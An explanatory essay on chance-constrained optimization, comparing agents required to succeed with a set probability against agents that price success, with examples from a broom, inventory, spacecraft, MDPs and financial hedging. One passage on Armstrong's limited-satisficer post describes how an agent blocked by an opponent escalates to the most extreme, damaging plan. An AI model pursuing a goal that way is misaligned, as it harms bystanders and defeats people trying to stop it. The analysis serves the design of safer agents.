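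The required probability of 0.999 applies separately to the thrust limit in each of roughly 40 segments of the flight and to the flyby. By Boole's inequality, this guarantees only a probability of at least about 0.96 that all the conditions hold together, although exceeding the thrust limit in one segment would not necessarily end the mission. Oguri and Lantoine also simulated 100 flights, and their spread broadly matched the calculated spread. That is too few flights to test a failure rate of one in a thousand, since even no failures in 100 would be consistent with a rate of nearly 3%.

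The Ceres planner uses linear equations to approximate the spacecraft's motion around its planned path. Koh, Bang and Han (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds*, examine what happens when such an approximation is poor. They simulate a 12-second descent inspired by planetary landings, with drag and other effects that depend on the vehicle's position and speed. The vehicle must stay between two walls and above the ground, each with probability at least 0.95 at every step before the last. The controller mainly minimizes control effort, with smaller terms for smoothness and corrections.

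One study compares a standard linear method with a robust one that calculates the largest error the approximation could introduce and allows for it. The robust method also assumes only that the distribution of errors has a single peak, not that it is normal. Over 5,000 simulated descents, the violation rate at the worst step was 40.3% for the linear method and 0.04% for the robust one. The robust method used about 4% more total control effort (41.5 versus 40.0).

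The 40.3% violation rate occurred at the final step, which the 0.95 requirement did not cover. It is more worrying that the linear method underestimated the violation rate. The method never predicted a rate above 21.1% at any step, and the highest real rate was about twice that.

The robust method, by contrast, is too cautious and fails far less often than the 5% allowed. This is partly because it reserves one percentage point of that 5% for the chance that the vehicle leaves the region where the error bounds are valid, and divides that point equally among the 25 steps. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that optimized shares would be less conservative, but they kept equal shares because they simplify each round of the optimization.

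## Is this the same as maximizing success at a price?

Mickey could drop the required probability and instead tell the broom what a full cauldron is worth to him. The broom would then be a priced maximizer. At a price of 100, it would choose plan C, just as it does with a required probability of 0.95. The two designs are nearly interchangeable for a fixed list of plans with known costs, but they behave very differently once the costs change.

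### From a price to a requirement

One direction of the link always holds. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved it for any objective and any constraints, smooth or not. Let λ be the price, and suppose that policy π* maximizes λ × P(success) − cost. Compare it with any policy π that is at least as likely to succeed:

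λP(π*) − cost(π*) ≥ λP(π) − cost(π)

cost(π) − cost(π*) ≥ λ[P(π) − P(π*)]

cost(π) − cost(π*) ≥ 0

The first line holds because π* is the best policy at this price, and the second rearranges it. The third follows because π is at least as likely to succeed as π* and the price is not negative. So every policy that succeeds at least as often as π* costs at least as much, and an agent required to succeed with probability at least P(π*) could also choose π*. Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, though he did not promise that it would find one for every problem.

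The cauldron menu shows how it can fail to. These are the plans that a priced maximizer chooses:

| Price of success | Plan | Probability of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 to 13.3 | A | 0.80 | 1 |
| 13.3 to 175 | C | 0.95 | 3 |
| 175 to 100,000 | D | 0.99 | 10 |
| Above 100,000 | E | 0.9999 | 1,000 |

Each boundary is the extra cost of the next plan divided by the probability it adds. Moving from A to C costs 2 more and adds 0.15 to the probability of success, so it is worthwhile when the price exceeds 2 / 0.15, or about 13.3.

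Plan B is missing from the table. It has a probability of 0.90 and costs 2.6, so it is the cheapest single plan for a required probability of 0.90. But no price selects it, because it beats A only at prices above 16 and C only at prices below 8. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) warned in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that many practical problems have no multipliers that lead exactly to the required solution, although some multipliers may come close enough to be useful.

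This can happen even when the planner has a continuous range of choices. Suppose the heating-oil company faces demand averaging 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and pays 1 per unit of stock. If it receives a fixed price for meeting all demand, it should stock nothing at any price below about 139. Just above 139, it should jump to about 129 units, which gives a 0.92 probability of meeting demand. The first hundred units cost a lot and give only an even chance of success, so they are worth buying only if the company buys more. A required probability of 0.90 needs 125.6 units, an amount the company would not choose at any price.

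### Tossing a coin

There is a cheaper way than B to reach 0.90. The broom can choose at random between A and C, with probability 1/3 for A and 2/3 for C:

probability of success = (1/3 × 0.80) + (2/3 × 0.95) = 0.90

expected cost = (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 3) = 2.33

On a graph of cost against probability, B lies slightly above the straight line from A to C. The broom can reach any point on that line by choosing randomly between A and C with the right odds. A price can select only the corners of the graph's lower edge. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* makes the same point about yes-or-no investment problems, where multipliers can find a solution only if it is an extreme point, or corner.

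If random choices are allowed, the price for a required probability of 0.90 is 13.3. At that price A and C are equally good, and so is every mixture of them, including the one that reaches exactly 0.90. Brooks and Geoffrion found their multipliers by solving a linear program over such mixtures. They added that if random choice makes sense in an application, the planner should include it in the problem from the start.

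Choosing between plans at random probably doesn't make sense for the broom. On a third of mornings it would follow plan A, which fails one time in five, and its chance of success is 0.90 only before it picks a plan. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on decisions with several objectives, argues that random choice is hard to get people to accept in practice because it raises questions about accountability and explanation. A driver who asks why a car took the riskier route would not be satisfied to hear that it chose at random.

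Randomizing also has an odd effect when the required probability is close to 1. With a required probability of 0.995, a broom that must choose a single plan chooses E and floods the workshop every time. A broom that may randomize chooses D or E with almost equal probability, so it floods the workshop about half the time, at an expected cost of about 510.

### What one more percentage point costs

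When random choices are allowed, the graph of lowest cost against required probability is a series of straight lines connecting Nothing, A, C, D and E. The slope of each line is the shadow price, the extra cost per unit of required probability. Between A and C it is 13.3, or about 0.13 per percentage point. It rises to 1.75 per percentage point between C and D, and to 1,000 per percentage point between D and E.

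The line has a corner at exactly 0.95. Lowering the requirement slightly saves money at a rate of 13.3, while raising it slightly costs money at a rate of 175. Every price between those two rates therefore leads to C, so a designer who wants 0.95 needs only a rough guess at the price. Someone who sets the requirement at 0.995 without looking at the menu implicitly values a full cauldron at 100,000.

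The heating-oil problem has no corners, so each required probability has one shadow price. It is about 194 at 0.95, 750 at 0.99 and 5,940 at 0.999. The shadow price rises quickly, even though the stock needed rises gently, because each extra unit of stock adds less probability than the last.

A designer can also put a price on something other than success. According to *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems*, several kinds of scheduling and inventory problems that minimize expected loss have chance-constrained equivalents. Suppose the oil company loses 20 for every unit of demand it cannot meet, rather than a fixed sum for any shortage. It should keep adding stock until the probability of needing the next unit falls to 1/20. This happens at 132.9 units, where the probability of meeting all demand is 0.95. So a company that requires 0.95 acts as if each missing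 unit cost it 20 times as much as stocking one. That ratio may be easier to check than the probability itself.

### Tasks with many decisions

The broom has six plans to choose from, but a task with many steps can have more policies than anyone could list. The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's state and action at each step determine the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits on totals other than the one the agent optimizes. The success-constrained agent fits this model if reaching the goal earns a single point, because the expected number of points is then the probability of success.

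With a price on success, a planner can work backward from the end, one state at a time. It can't do this when the whole task must meet a fixed probability of success, but it can use a linear program to choose the actions for all states together.

The unknowns in the linear program are the quantities x(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Together they form an occupation measure. For a task that is sure to end, the problem is

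minimize Σ cost(s, a) × x(s, a)

subject to three conditions:

- For each state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = P(start in s) + Σ x(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′). The agent acts in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there.
- Σ x(s, a) × P(goal | s, a) ≥ p. The expected number of arrivals at the goal, which is the probability of success, is at least p.
- No x(s, a) is negative.

Cost and probability of success are weighted sums of the unknowns, so the program is linear, however complicated the policies are. The solution also gives the policy, in which the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a). If two actions in the same state have positive values, the agent chooses between them at random.

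The agent rarely needs to randomize in many states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that for discounted totals, where later steps count for less, some optimal policy under M constraints uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With a single chance constraint, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions. If randomness is prohibited, the best remaining policy may be much worse, and the problem can be harder to solve. The post on constrained processes shows that with two constraints, even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies both is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

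### When a price is enough

For any price λ, the quantity

min over π of {cost(π) + λ[p − P(π)]}

is a lower bound on the cost of meeting the requirement, since the bracket is zero or negative for every policy that meets it. Strong duality means that at the best price, this bound equals the lowest cost. At p = 0.90 on the cauldron menu, the best bound is 2.33. The cheapest single plan costs 2.6, which leaves a duality gap of 0.27, and the coin toss costs 2.33, which leaves none.

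The same reasoning covers constrained Markov decision processes. The average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy, so random choices fill in the line between any two policies, as they did between A and C. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that there is no gap for some broad classes of problem in which the agent minimizes total expected cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for discounted problems with continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare (Slater's condition).

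They conclude that prices and requirements lead to the same set of trade-offs between objectives. But they add that the relationship between the two is not simple, and that specifying a requirement is often much easier than finding the price that produces it.

The result depends on knowing the transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent knows one of these probabilities only to within a range, and the constraint has to hold in the worst case. This creates a gap, which disappears when the range narrows to a single value.

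Even without a gap, the right price may not lead to the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in room 1 and at least a third in room 2, and should spend as much of the rest as possible in room 0. From room 0 it has to move to room 1 or room 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to room 0. The solution is to choose between the two available actions in each room with equal probability, which divides the agent's time equally among the rooms.

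If prices replace the requirements, each step in room 0 earns 1, and each step in room 1 or room 2 earns the price the designer sets for that room. If both prices are below 1, the agent spends half its time in room 0, the most it can. If the price for room 1 is the highest of the three rewards, the agent stays in room 1 forever, and likewise for room 2. The right policy is optimal only if both prices are 1, but then every policy is optimal because every room earns the same, so the prices don't identify the right one.

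Standard methods for a single reward make this worse, because they usually return a policy without randomness. On the cauldron menu at a price of 13.3, such a method would return A or C, and A does not meet the requirement of 0.90. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this by letting the prices change while the agent is running, so that the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) claims more generally that no fixed reward function can express the wider class of problems that includes constrained processes.

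### Finding the price by trial and error

In *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2022) steered a small simulated robot toward a target in a walled area with an obstacle in the middle, while random disturbances pushed it off course. The robot failed if it touched the outer wall or the obstacle. They wanted to limit its probability of failure, but they replaced the limit with a penalty for failing and tried several values by hand.

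| Penalty for failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9987 |
| 0.09 | 0.9363 |
| 0.10 | 0.8442 |
| 0.11 | 0.6672 |
| 0.12 | 0.4292 |
| 0.13 | 0.2264 |

Raising the penalty from 0.10 to 0.13 cuts the probability of failure from 84% to 23%, so a designer who was wrong about the penalty by a quarter would get a robot that behaves very differently. None of these penalties gives a probability of success near 0.95, so a designer who wanted that would have to raise the penalty further. On the cauldron menu, by contrast, any price from 13.3 to 175 gives the same plan.

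At the lowest penalty for failure, the controls push the robot toward a wall from most of the area. The robot accumulates a running cost that grows with its distance from the target, and this accumulation stops when it fails. If the penalty is small enough, crashing early therefore gives a lower total cost.

The 2022 paper left the relationship between the penalty and the permitted probability of failure for future work. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, work it out. Their method starts with no penalty. If the resulting policy fails too often, it sets a positive penalty and corrects it after each round:

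new penalty = old penalty + step size × (probability of failure − failure allowance)

The penalty rises while the robot fails too often and falls when the robot is safer than required. Under three assumptions, there is no duality gap, and the best policy at the final penalty is also the lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement.

The first assumption is that disturbances act on the robot through the same channels as its controls, with a lower control cost in directions with more noise. The second is that some policy fails less often than the allowance permits. The third is that the probability of failure changes continuously with the penalty, which the paper conjectures is true under mild conditions but does not prove. This continuity also makes coin tosses unnecessary. In the broom example, the probability jumps from 0.80 to 0.95 at a price of 13.3, so reaching any value in between requires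 a coin toss. The robot's probability passes through every intermediate value, so some penalty produces exactly the probability the designer wants.

If the final penalty is above zero, the robot's probability of failure equals the allowance.

### When the costs change

So far the menu has stayed fixed. Suppose Mickey sets either a price of 100 or a required probability of 0.95, and then every cost on the menu changes by the same factor.

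| Change in all costs | Price of 100 | Required probability of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10,000 | E, paying 0.1 | C, paying 0.0003 |
| No change | C, paying 3 | C, paying 3 |
| Multiplied by 10 | A, paying 10 | C, paying 30 |
| Multiplied by 100 | Nothing, paying 0 | C, paying 300 |

If costs rise a hundredfold, even plan A costs 100 for a 0.80 chance of a success worth 100, so the priced maximizer gives up. The success-constrained agent still takes C, at a cost of 300. It would take C at a cost of 3 million if costs rose a millionfold instead, because it doesn't compare the cost with the value of success.

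The priced maximizer has a ceiling on its expected cost, but a planner constrained to reach a given probability of success does not. The maximizer can always do nothing for a net value of zero, so it never chooses a plan whose expected cost is more than the price multiplied by the probability of success. With a price of 100, its expected cost is never more than 100.

People sometimes want this. The passenger in the automated aircraft accepted a 0.0001% chance of flying into a storm, and would probably not want the aircraft to take a greater risk because fuel had become expensive. But a person who asks for a full cauldron usually means "if it isn't too much trouble", and the success-constrained broom cannot represent that condition.

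The constraint works better in the top row of the table. When costs fall far enough, the priced maximizer chooses E and floods the workshop to gain less than one percentage point in its probability of success, while the success-constrained agent stays with C. A more capable agent can do many things at lower cost, so a price that restrained a weak agent may not restrain a strong one. The priced maximizer is the more dangerous design when costs get low, and the success-constrained agent is more dangerous when they get high.

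Someone who tries to prevent success can raise its cost. Suppose a neighbor who is tired of the noise locks the well, which rules out plan C. Both agents move to D. If the neighbor then blocks D, the priced maximizer settles for B, at a cost of 2.6. The success-constrained agent has only one acceptable plan left, so the neighbor's attempts to stop it lead it to choose E, the most extreme plan, which costs 1,000 and floods the workshop.

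Armstrong's post on AI control, *Defining a limited satisficer*, tries to describe the agent people have in mind when they talk about satisficing. This agent reaches its goal with little effort and little disturbance to the outside world, and if it can't, it accepts not reaching the goal. In the comments, one reader suggests minimizing a measure of effort and side effects while keeping the agent's score above a threshold, which has the same form as the success-constrained agent. Another suggests subtracting disruption and effort from the agent's utility, as a priced maximizer does.

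Another comment points out that a satisficer may do very little while its threshold is easy to reach, but "would use everything it has" to stop an opponent who makes the threshold hard to reach. Armstrong replies that he wants to avoid this behavior. He says people look at what is achievable and how hard it is before they set a threshold, and he would like to automate that assessment too.

A threshold that falls as the task gets harder works much like a price. In the table, the priced maximizer's probability of success drops from 0.95 to 0.80 and then to 0 as costs rise. So Armstrong's request could lead a designer back to choosing a price, which tends to produce too much certainty when costs are low.

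### When no plan is good enough

If Mickey asks for a probability of 0.99999, which no plan on the menu reaches, the broom needs a fallback.

The post on constrained processes explains that, with a single requirement, the planner can check whether any policy qualifies by finding the highest achievable value and comparing it with the threshold. For the broom, this means working out the success maximizer's plan, so by the time it discovers that 0.99999 is unachievable, it has already found plan E.

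Maximizing success is the easiest fallback to add, but it is the worst one for the broom because it turns a small mistake by the designer into a flood. Two other procedures that seem reasonable also lead the broom to choose E. One is to lower the requirement gradually until some plan qualifies, much as Simon suggested that people lower their aspirations. If the requirement starts at 0.99999, E is the first plan to qualify. The other is to use the 2025 method for adjusting the penalty when its assumption that some policy has a probability of failure below the allowance doesn't hold. The probability of failure then stays above the allowance in every round, so the penalty keeps rising, and the broom chooses E once the penalty passes 100,000. Learning algorithms that adjust a penalty in the same way could have the same problem.

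For an aircraft already in the air, though, maximizing success can be the right fallback. If a gust leaves it with no route that meets the passenger's 0.0001% limit, it should probably take the safest route available, because it can't stop.

**Doing nothing** is safe for the broom, since the only loss is that the cauldron doesn't get filled. But it makes the broom's behavior change abruptly. With a requirement of 0.9999, the broom spends 1,000 and floods the workshop, and with a slightly higher one it stays in the cupboard. A designer also has to define "nothing" for a task already underway, where stopping halfway may be worse than finishing or never starting.

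**Asking** lets Mickey correct his mistake. The broom could tell him that 0.99999 is impossible, and that 0.95 would cost 3, 0.99 would cost 10 and 0.9999 would cost 1,000. Most people seeing this list would choose 0.95 or 0.99. The list would also be useful when E does qualify, since a jump in cost from 10 to 1,000 suggests that the requirement was a mistake even if the broom can meet it. But somebody has to be available to answer, and the broom still needs a fallback while it waits. The broom can simply do nothing, but the aircraft needs a safe route to fly until the answer comes.

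## What does the agent do with the failures it is allowed?

A required success probability of 0.95 allows an agent to fail in up to 5% of cases. An agent that minimizes cost does better by choosing where to fail than by failing at random, and it reduces cost the most by failing in the cases where success would cost the most.

### The cutoff rule

Suppose the broom can tell, before it starts, what kind of morning it faces. Giving up costs nothing.

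| Well | Share of mornings | Cost of filling the cauldron | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Low | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Frozen | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |

Filling the cauldron every morning costs 6.1 on average. With a required success probability of 0.95, the broom fills it when the well is full or low and stays in the cupboard when the well is frozen. This lowers the average cost to 1.1.

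The same thing happens with any list of scenarios. Let rᵢ be the probability of scenario i, cᵢ the cost of succeeding in it, and xᵢ the probability that the agent tries. The problem is

minimize Σ rᵢcᵢxᵢ subject to Σ rᵢxᵢ ≥ p, with each xᵢ between 0 and 1

Putting a price λ on success turns this into minimizing

Σ rᵢ(cᵢ − λ)xᵢ + λp

Each scenario now has its own term, so the agent can decide about each one separately. Trying makes the total smaller only where the cost of success, cᵢ, is below λ, so the agent succeeds in those scenarios and gives up in the rest. The cutoff λ is the shadow price of the requirement. In the example, any cutoff between 4 and 100 gives the plan that costs 1.1.

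In a scenario exactly at the cutoff, the agent succeeds just often enough to reach the required probability. If the required probability were 0.97, the broom would fill the cauldron on two-fifths of the frozen mornings, at an average cost of 3.1.

How well the agent can do this depends on what it knows. If the broom had to commit to the same effort every morning without looking at the well, it would need 4 units of effort each time to reach a 0.95 probability of success. If it could stop as soon as it succeeded, or after 4 units without success, it would use 1.3 units on average. If it knew the state of the well in advance, the average would fall to 1.1. An agent with better information meets the same requirement with less effort, and its failures are more concentrated in the hard cases.

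This is largely good news for someone worried about extreme behavior. The frozen mornings are the ones when the broom would have to do something drastic, and they account for about four-fifths of the cost of always succeeding.

Giving up on the hard cases is less welcome when those cases are people. Suppose an ambulance service has to reach 95% of callers within eight minutes at the lowest cost. It would give up on the most remote villages, where the chance of a timely ambulance would be close to zero instead of 95%. A separate requirement for each village would prevent this but cost more.

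### Hedging most of the time

Banks face a version of this problem when they sell options. A call option gives the customer the right to buy a stock later at a fixed price, so the bank owes more the higher the stock goes. To hedge, the bank puts up capital and trades in the stock so that its portfolio will cover what it owes. In an idealized market, a bank that starts with enough capital can do this in every scenario. In *Quantile hedging*, Föllmer and Leukert (1999) ask what an investor can do if they are unwilling to put up that much and will accept a hedge that succeeds with high probability.

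One problem is to find the least capital that covers the claim with probability at least 1 − ε. Let aᵢ be today's market price of receiving 1 in scenario i, and Hᵢ what the bank will owe in that scenario. Covering the scenario costs aᵢHᵢ and adds its probability rᵢ to the probability of success, so the cost per unit of probability is aᵢHᵢ / rᵢ. For the cheapest hedge, the bank leaves scenarios uncovered, starting with the highest ratio, until their total probability reaches ε.

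Föllmer and Leukert prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests that should detect a real effect as often as possible while raising a false alarm with at most some fixed probability. The best test raises the alarm for the observations that are most likely under the effect relative to their probability without it. In the hedging problem, the failure allowance replaces the false-alarm rate, and the capital saved replaces the detection rate.

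They work through an example with an extremely volatile stock that starts at a price of 1. The customer may buy it for 0.5 after ten units of time, and a full hedge costs about 0.92. The last column follows from their formulas.

| Failure allowance | Capital needed, as a share of a full hedge | The hedge fails if the stock ends above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 49% | about 180 |
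| 0.10 | 33% | about 58 |

Accepting a 5% chance of failure halves the capital the hedge needs, but the hedge then fails in exactly the scenarios where the bank owes the most. In those scenarios the portfolio is worth nothing, and a bank that saved about 0.47 in capital owes at least 180.

The best hedge abandons the scenarios that cost the most to cover per unit of probability, which are not always those with the largest debts. If the stock's expected growth is high enough relative to its volatility, covering very high prices costs little relative to their probability, and the best hedge fails in a middle range of prices.

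Lindberg (2009) shows, in *Optimal partial hedging in a discrete-time market as a knapsack problem*, that when a market has finitely many scenarios, choosing which ones to cover is like packing a knapsack of limited size. The hedger ranks the scenarios by probability per unit of cost and covers them in that order until the money runs out. This method is exact if the hedger can cover part of a scenario, and otherwise close to exact when each scenario is unlikely.

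So far the portfolio could never fall below zero. Lindberg also considers a hedger who can go into debt. The plan most likely to succeed then covers every scenario except the least likely one and puts the entire loss there.

Suppose a bank will owe 10 in each of 100 scenarios, all equally likely and equally priced. A full hedge costs 10, and covering 99 scenarios costs 9.9. A bank with only 5 can still cover those 99 by promising to pay 490 in the last one:

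(5 − 9.9) / 0.01 = −490

With the 10 it already owes there, it ends up 500 short. If it starts with nothing, it ends up 1,000 short, and its probability of success is still 0.99. An agent told to minimize starting capital at a required probability of 0.99 would have no cheapest plan, because it could always start with less and owe more in the last scenario. Doing so lowers the recorded cost but not the intended cost, which would include the debt.

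### Investors with a limit on value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed with a given probability, such as 1%, over a given period. Banks use it to measure risk, and many try to keep it below a limit. Such a limit is a chance constraint on their final wealth.

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), study how this constraint changes an investor's choices. Their investor maximizes the expected utility of final wealth, which makes the objective different from minimizing cost, but the constraint has the familiar form:

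P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α

They compare this investor with one who has no limit and with one who must stay above the floor in every scenario.

The investor with the limit sorts scenarios into three groups. In good scenarios, wealth stays above the floor without protection. In a middle group, the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. The investor leaves the worst scenarios, which have a total probability of exactly α, unprotected because they are the most expensive to insure. The investor's wealth and attitude toward risk don't affect which scenarios are left unprotected.

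The money that protects the middle group comes out of the good and the worst scenarios. So when a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would be without the limit. For a standard family of utility functions and a simple market model, Basak and Shapiro prove that expected losses in the worst scenarios are at least as high with the limit as without it. The increase in their calculations is modest, between 1% and 10%.

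When the market has fallen and wealth could still end up on either side of the cutoff, the limit also leads the investor to hold more stock than they would without it. A rise would bring wealth back to the floor, and a further fall would lead to scenarios the investor has already given up on.

The result depends partly on the model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find that adding sudden price jumps moves the constrained investor closer to full insurance, which reduces the problem.

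### Harmless and disastrous failures

Critics often object that a chance constraint depends on how often a plan fails, not how badly. Föllmer and Leukert acknowledge that this is true of their own method, and Basak and Shapiro attribute the larger losses to it.

This also applies to the broom. Suppose Mickey lights the stove on frozen mornings, and a fire destroys the workshop if the cauldron is empty. That harm is 1,000, while an empty cauldron on any other morning is a nuisance with a harm of 1. The broom can reach a success probability of 0.95 by giving up on frozen mornings, at an average cost of 1.1 and an average harm of 50, or by giving up on mornings when the well is low, at an average cost of 5.9 and an average harm of 0.05. Mickey would gladly accept the extra cost of 4.8. The success-constrained broom picks the first plan because harm appears in neither the constraint nor the cost.

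The agent does not prefer disasters, and it would prevent them if doing so cost little. The danger comes when the worst failures also cost the most to avoid, as with the highest stock prices in the hedging example.

### Limiting the average harm

Mickey can replace the required probability with a limit on expected harm:

E[harm] ≤ h

The broom now ranks mornings by the cost of avoiding one unit of harm. That cost is 0.1 when the well is frozen, 1 when it is full and 4 when it is low, so the frozen mornings move from last place to first. With h = 0.05, the broom gives up only when the well is low.

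Föllmer and Leukert describe the same change for hedging, where the bank minimizes its expected shortfall, the average amount it cannot pay. The size of the claim then no longer affects the ranking, because covering a larger claim costs more but also reduces the shortfall by more. For their volatile stock, the formulas imply that the bank should cover the highest prices first, the reverse of what it did before.

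For investors, Basak and Shapiro propose the constraint

E[ξ × max(floor − final wealth, 0)] ≤ ε

where ξ is the market price of money in a scenario divided by the scenario's probability. An investor under this limit buys partial protection in the worst scenarios and ends up with at least as much there as an investor with no limit. The investor also never holds a larger share of stocks than the unlimited one. In their calculations, losses in the worst scenarios under the value-at-risk limit range from barely larger than under this one to about 16 times as large. Much of that range depends on how tightly the limit on expected losses is set.

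A limit on average harm is fairly easy to compute with, because for a list of scenarios like the broom's it adds only one linear inequality. Its weakness is that it can permit a rare catastrophe, since a 0.0001 chance of a harm of 500 counts the same as a 0.05 chance of a harm of 1.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst outcomes. Let Z be the amount by which a plan misses its target, so that Z is positive when the plan fails and negative when it succeeds with room to spare. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, give the formula, which in terms of the required probability is

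CVaR(Z) = min over τ of {τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / (1 − p)}

With p = 0.95, CVaR(Z) is the average of Z over the worst 5% of outcomes. The ordinary chance constraint requires only the mildest of those outcomes to be no worse than zero. Requiring CVaR(Z) ≤ 0 applies that limit to their average, so a plan can miss by a huge amount in a few of them only if it meets the constraint by a wide margin in others.

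This condition guarantees the chance constraint, for a simple reason. For any positive number t, the quantity max(1 + Z/t, 0) is at least 1 whenever the plan fails, and it is never negative. Therefore

P(Z > 0) ≤ E[max(1 + Z/t, 0)]

If the right side is at most 1 − p for some t, the plan fails with probability at most 1 − p. Multiplying this inequality by t and setting τ = −t gives the CVaR condition.

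The drawback is that the CVaR condition is more conservative than required. In the heating-oil example, meeting demand with probability 0.95 took 132.9 units of stock. The CVaR condition at the same level requires 141.3 units, which meets demand with probability 0.98. *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, gives an example with ten conditions and a required joint probability of 0.90. An approximation of the same form produced a plan that met all ten conditions in 96% of test samples.

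In exchange, the problem becomes convex if the miss is a convex function of the plan, as the heating-oil shortage is. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that CVaR gives the tightest approximation among those that bound the probability of failure by the average of a convex, increasing function. But they also point out that nobody knows an efficient way to calculate that average exactly, even in some simple cases. Planners can estimate it from samples, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, report that linear programming then makes many large problems practical. However, the estimate depends on few samples, since only 50 out of 1,000 fall in the worst 5%, and only one in the worst 0.1%.

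CVaR also needs a meaningful measure of how badly a plan fails. If Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the average of its worst 5% is above zero whenever failure is possible, so CVaR(Z) ≤ 0 holds only if success is certain. For a yes-or-no task, the designer has to apply CVaR to the harm instead. Mickey could require that the harm on the worst 5% of mornings average no more than 1. That limit alone would let the broom give up on every morning except the frozen ones, so he would also have to keep the required 0.95 probability of success.

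A designer can set several such limits, such as one for the worst 10% of losses and another for the worst 1%. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, use CVaR constraints at different levels to shape the whole distribution of losses.

### A separate allowance for each kind of failure

The passenger in the automated aircraft used a simpler method, accepting a far smaller chance of flying into a storm than of missing the schedule. In general, the designer lists the kinds of failure and gives each its own limit:

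P(failure of kind k) ≤ εₖ for every k

Structural engineers do something similar when they demand a higher reliability from structures whose collapse would do more harm.

With an allowance of 0.001 for fires and 0.05 for nuisances, the broom fills the cauldron on almost all frozen mornings. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Mornings abandoned | Average cost | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
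| Always succeed | None | 6.1 | 0 |
| Required probability of 0.95 | All frozen | 1.1 | 50 |
| Average harm at most 0.05 | All low | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Required probability of 0.95, and harm on the worst 5% averaging at most 1 | All low | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Separate allowances of 0.001 and 0.05 | All low, 1 in 50 frozen | 5.8 | 1.05 |

With separate allowances, Mickey has to group failures into kinds but doesn't have to put a number on the harm. Within each kind, the agent still has no reason to prefer a mild failure to a severe one, and no allowance limits the probability of a disaster that nobody listed.

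Very small allowances are also hard to check. One method draws many random scenarios and finds the lowest-cost plan that succeeds in all of them. For a problem with 200 variables and a failure allowance of 0.01, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that a standard bound requires 285,063 scenarios to be 99% sure that the plan meets the requirement. The number grows at least in inverse proportion to the allowance, so an allowance of one in a million would require billions.

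A planner can also set separate allowances by dividing one overall allowance among the conditions, as in risk allocation. This approximates the overall requirement, but Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints*, cite a result that the approximation can be poor even with the best possible division. When the planner knows only the means and covariances of the uncertain quantities, a worst-case version of CVaR can do better. It can be exact if the planner gives each condition the right weight, but finding those weights is a non-convex problem.

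Under all these replies, the broom goes back to work on frozen mornings, which saves the workshop at a cost of 100 each time. None of them limits the cost the broom may incur, and neither does the required probability.

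## Is a required probability a coherent preference?

The broom can stay in the cupboard on frozen mornings because its requirement applies to all mornings together. Mickey might instead require a 0.95 probability of success each morning, given what the broom can see. The broom would then have to fill the cauldron even when the well is frozen, and its average cost would rise from 1.1 to 6.1. It would do better not to look at the well and to exert the same 4 units of effort every morning.

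### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974) pointed out in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* that, under chance constraints, free information can make the decision maker worse off.

In a small version of the heating-oil problem, demand is 100 units with probability 0.95 and 1,000 units with probability 0.05. Stock costs 1 per unit, and the company must meet demand with probability at least 0.95. If it knows nothing more, it stocks 100 units and pays 100.

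Now suppose the company learns the demand before it orders, and has to meet demand with probability 0.95 given what it knows. Any order is now certain either to be enough or to fall short, so the company has to order enough every time. On average it pays

(0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 145

The information was free, and it raised the average cost by 45.

The result is different if the 0.95 only has to hold on average over everything the company might learn. The company then stocks 100 units when demand is low and nothing when demand is high. Its average cost is 95, so the information saves it 5.

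Partial information has similar effects. Suppose a forecaster predicts half of the high-demand winters and never gives a false alarm.

| What the company learns | Average cost if 0.95 applies after it learns | Average cost if 0.95 applies before it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The warning, if there is one | 122.5 | 97.5 |
| Exact demand | 145 | 95 |

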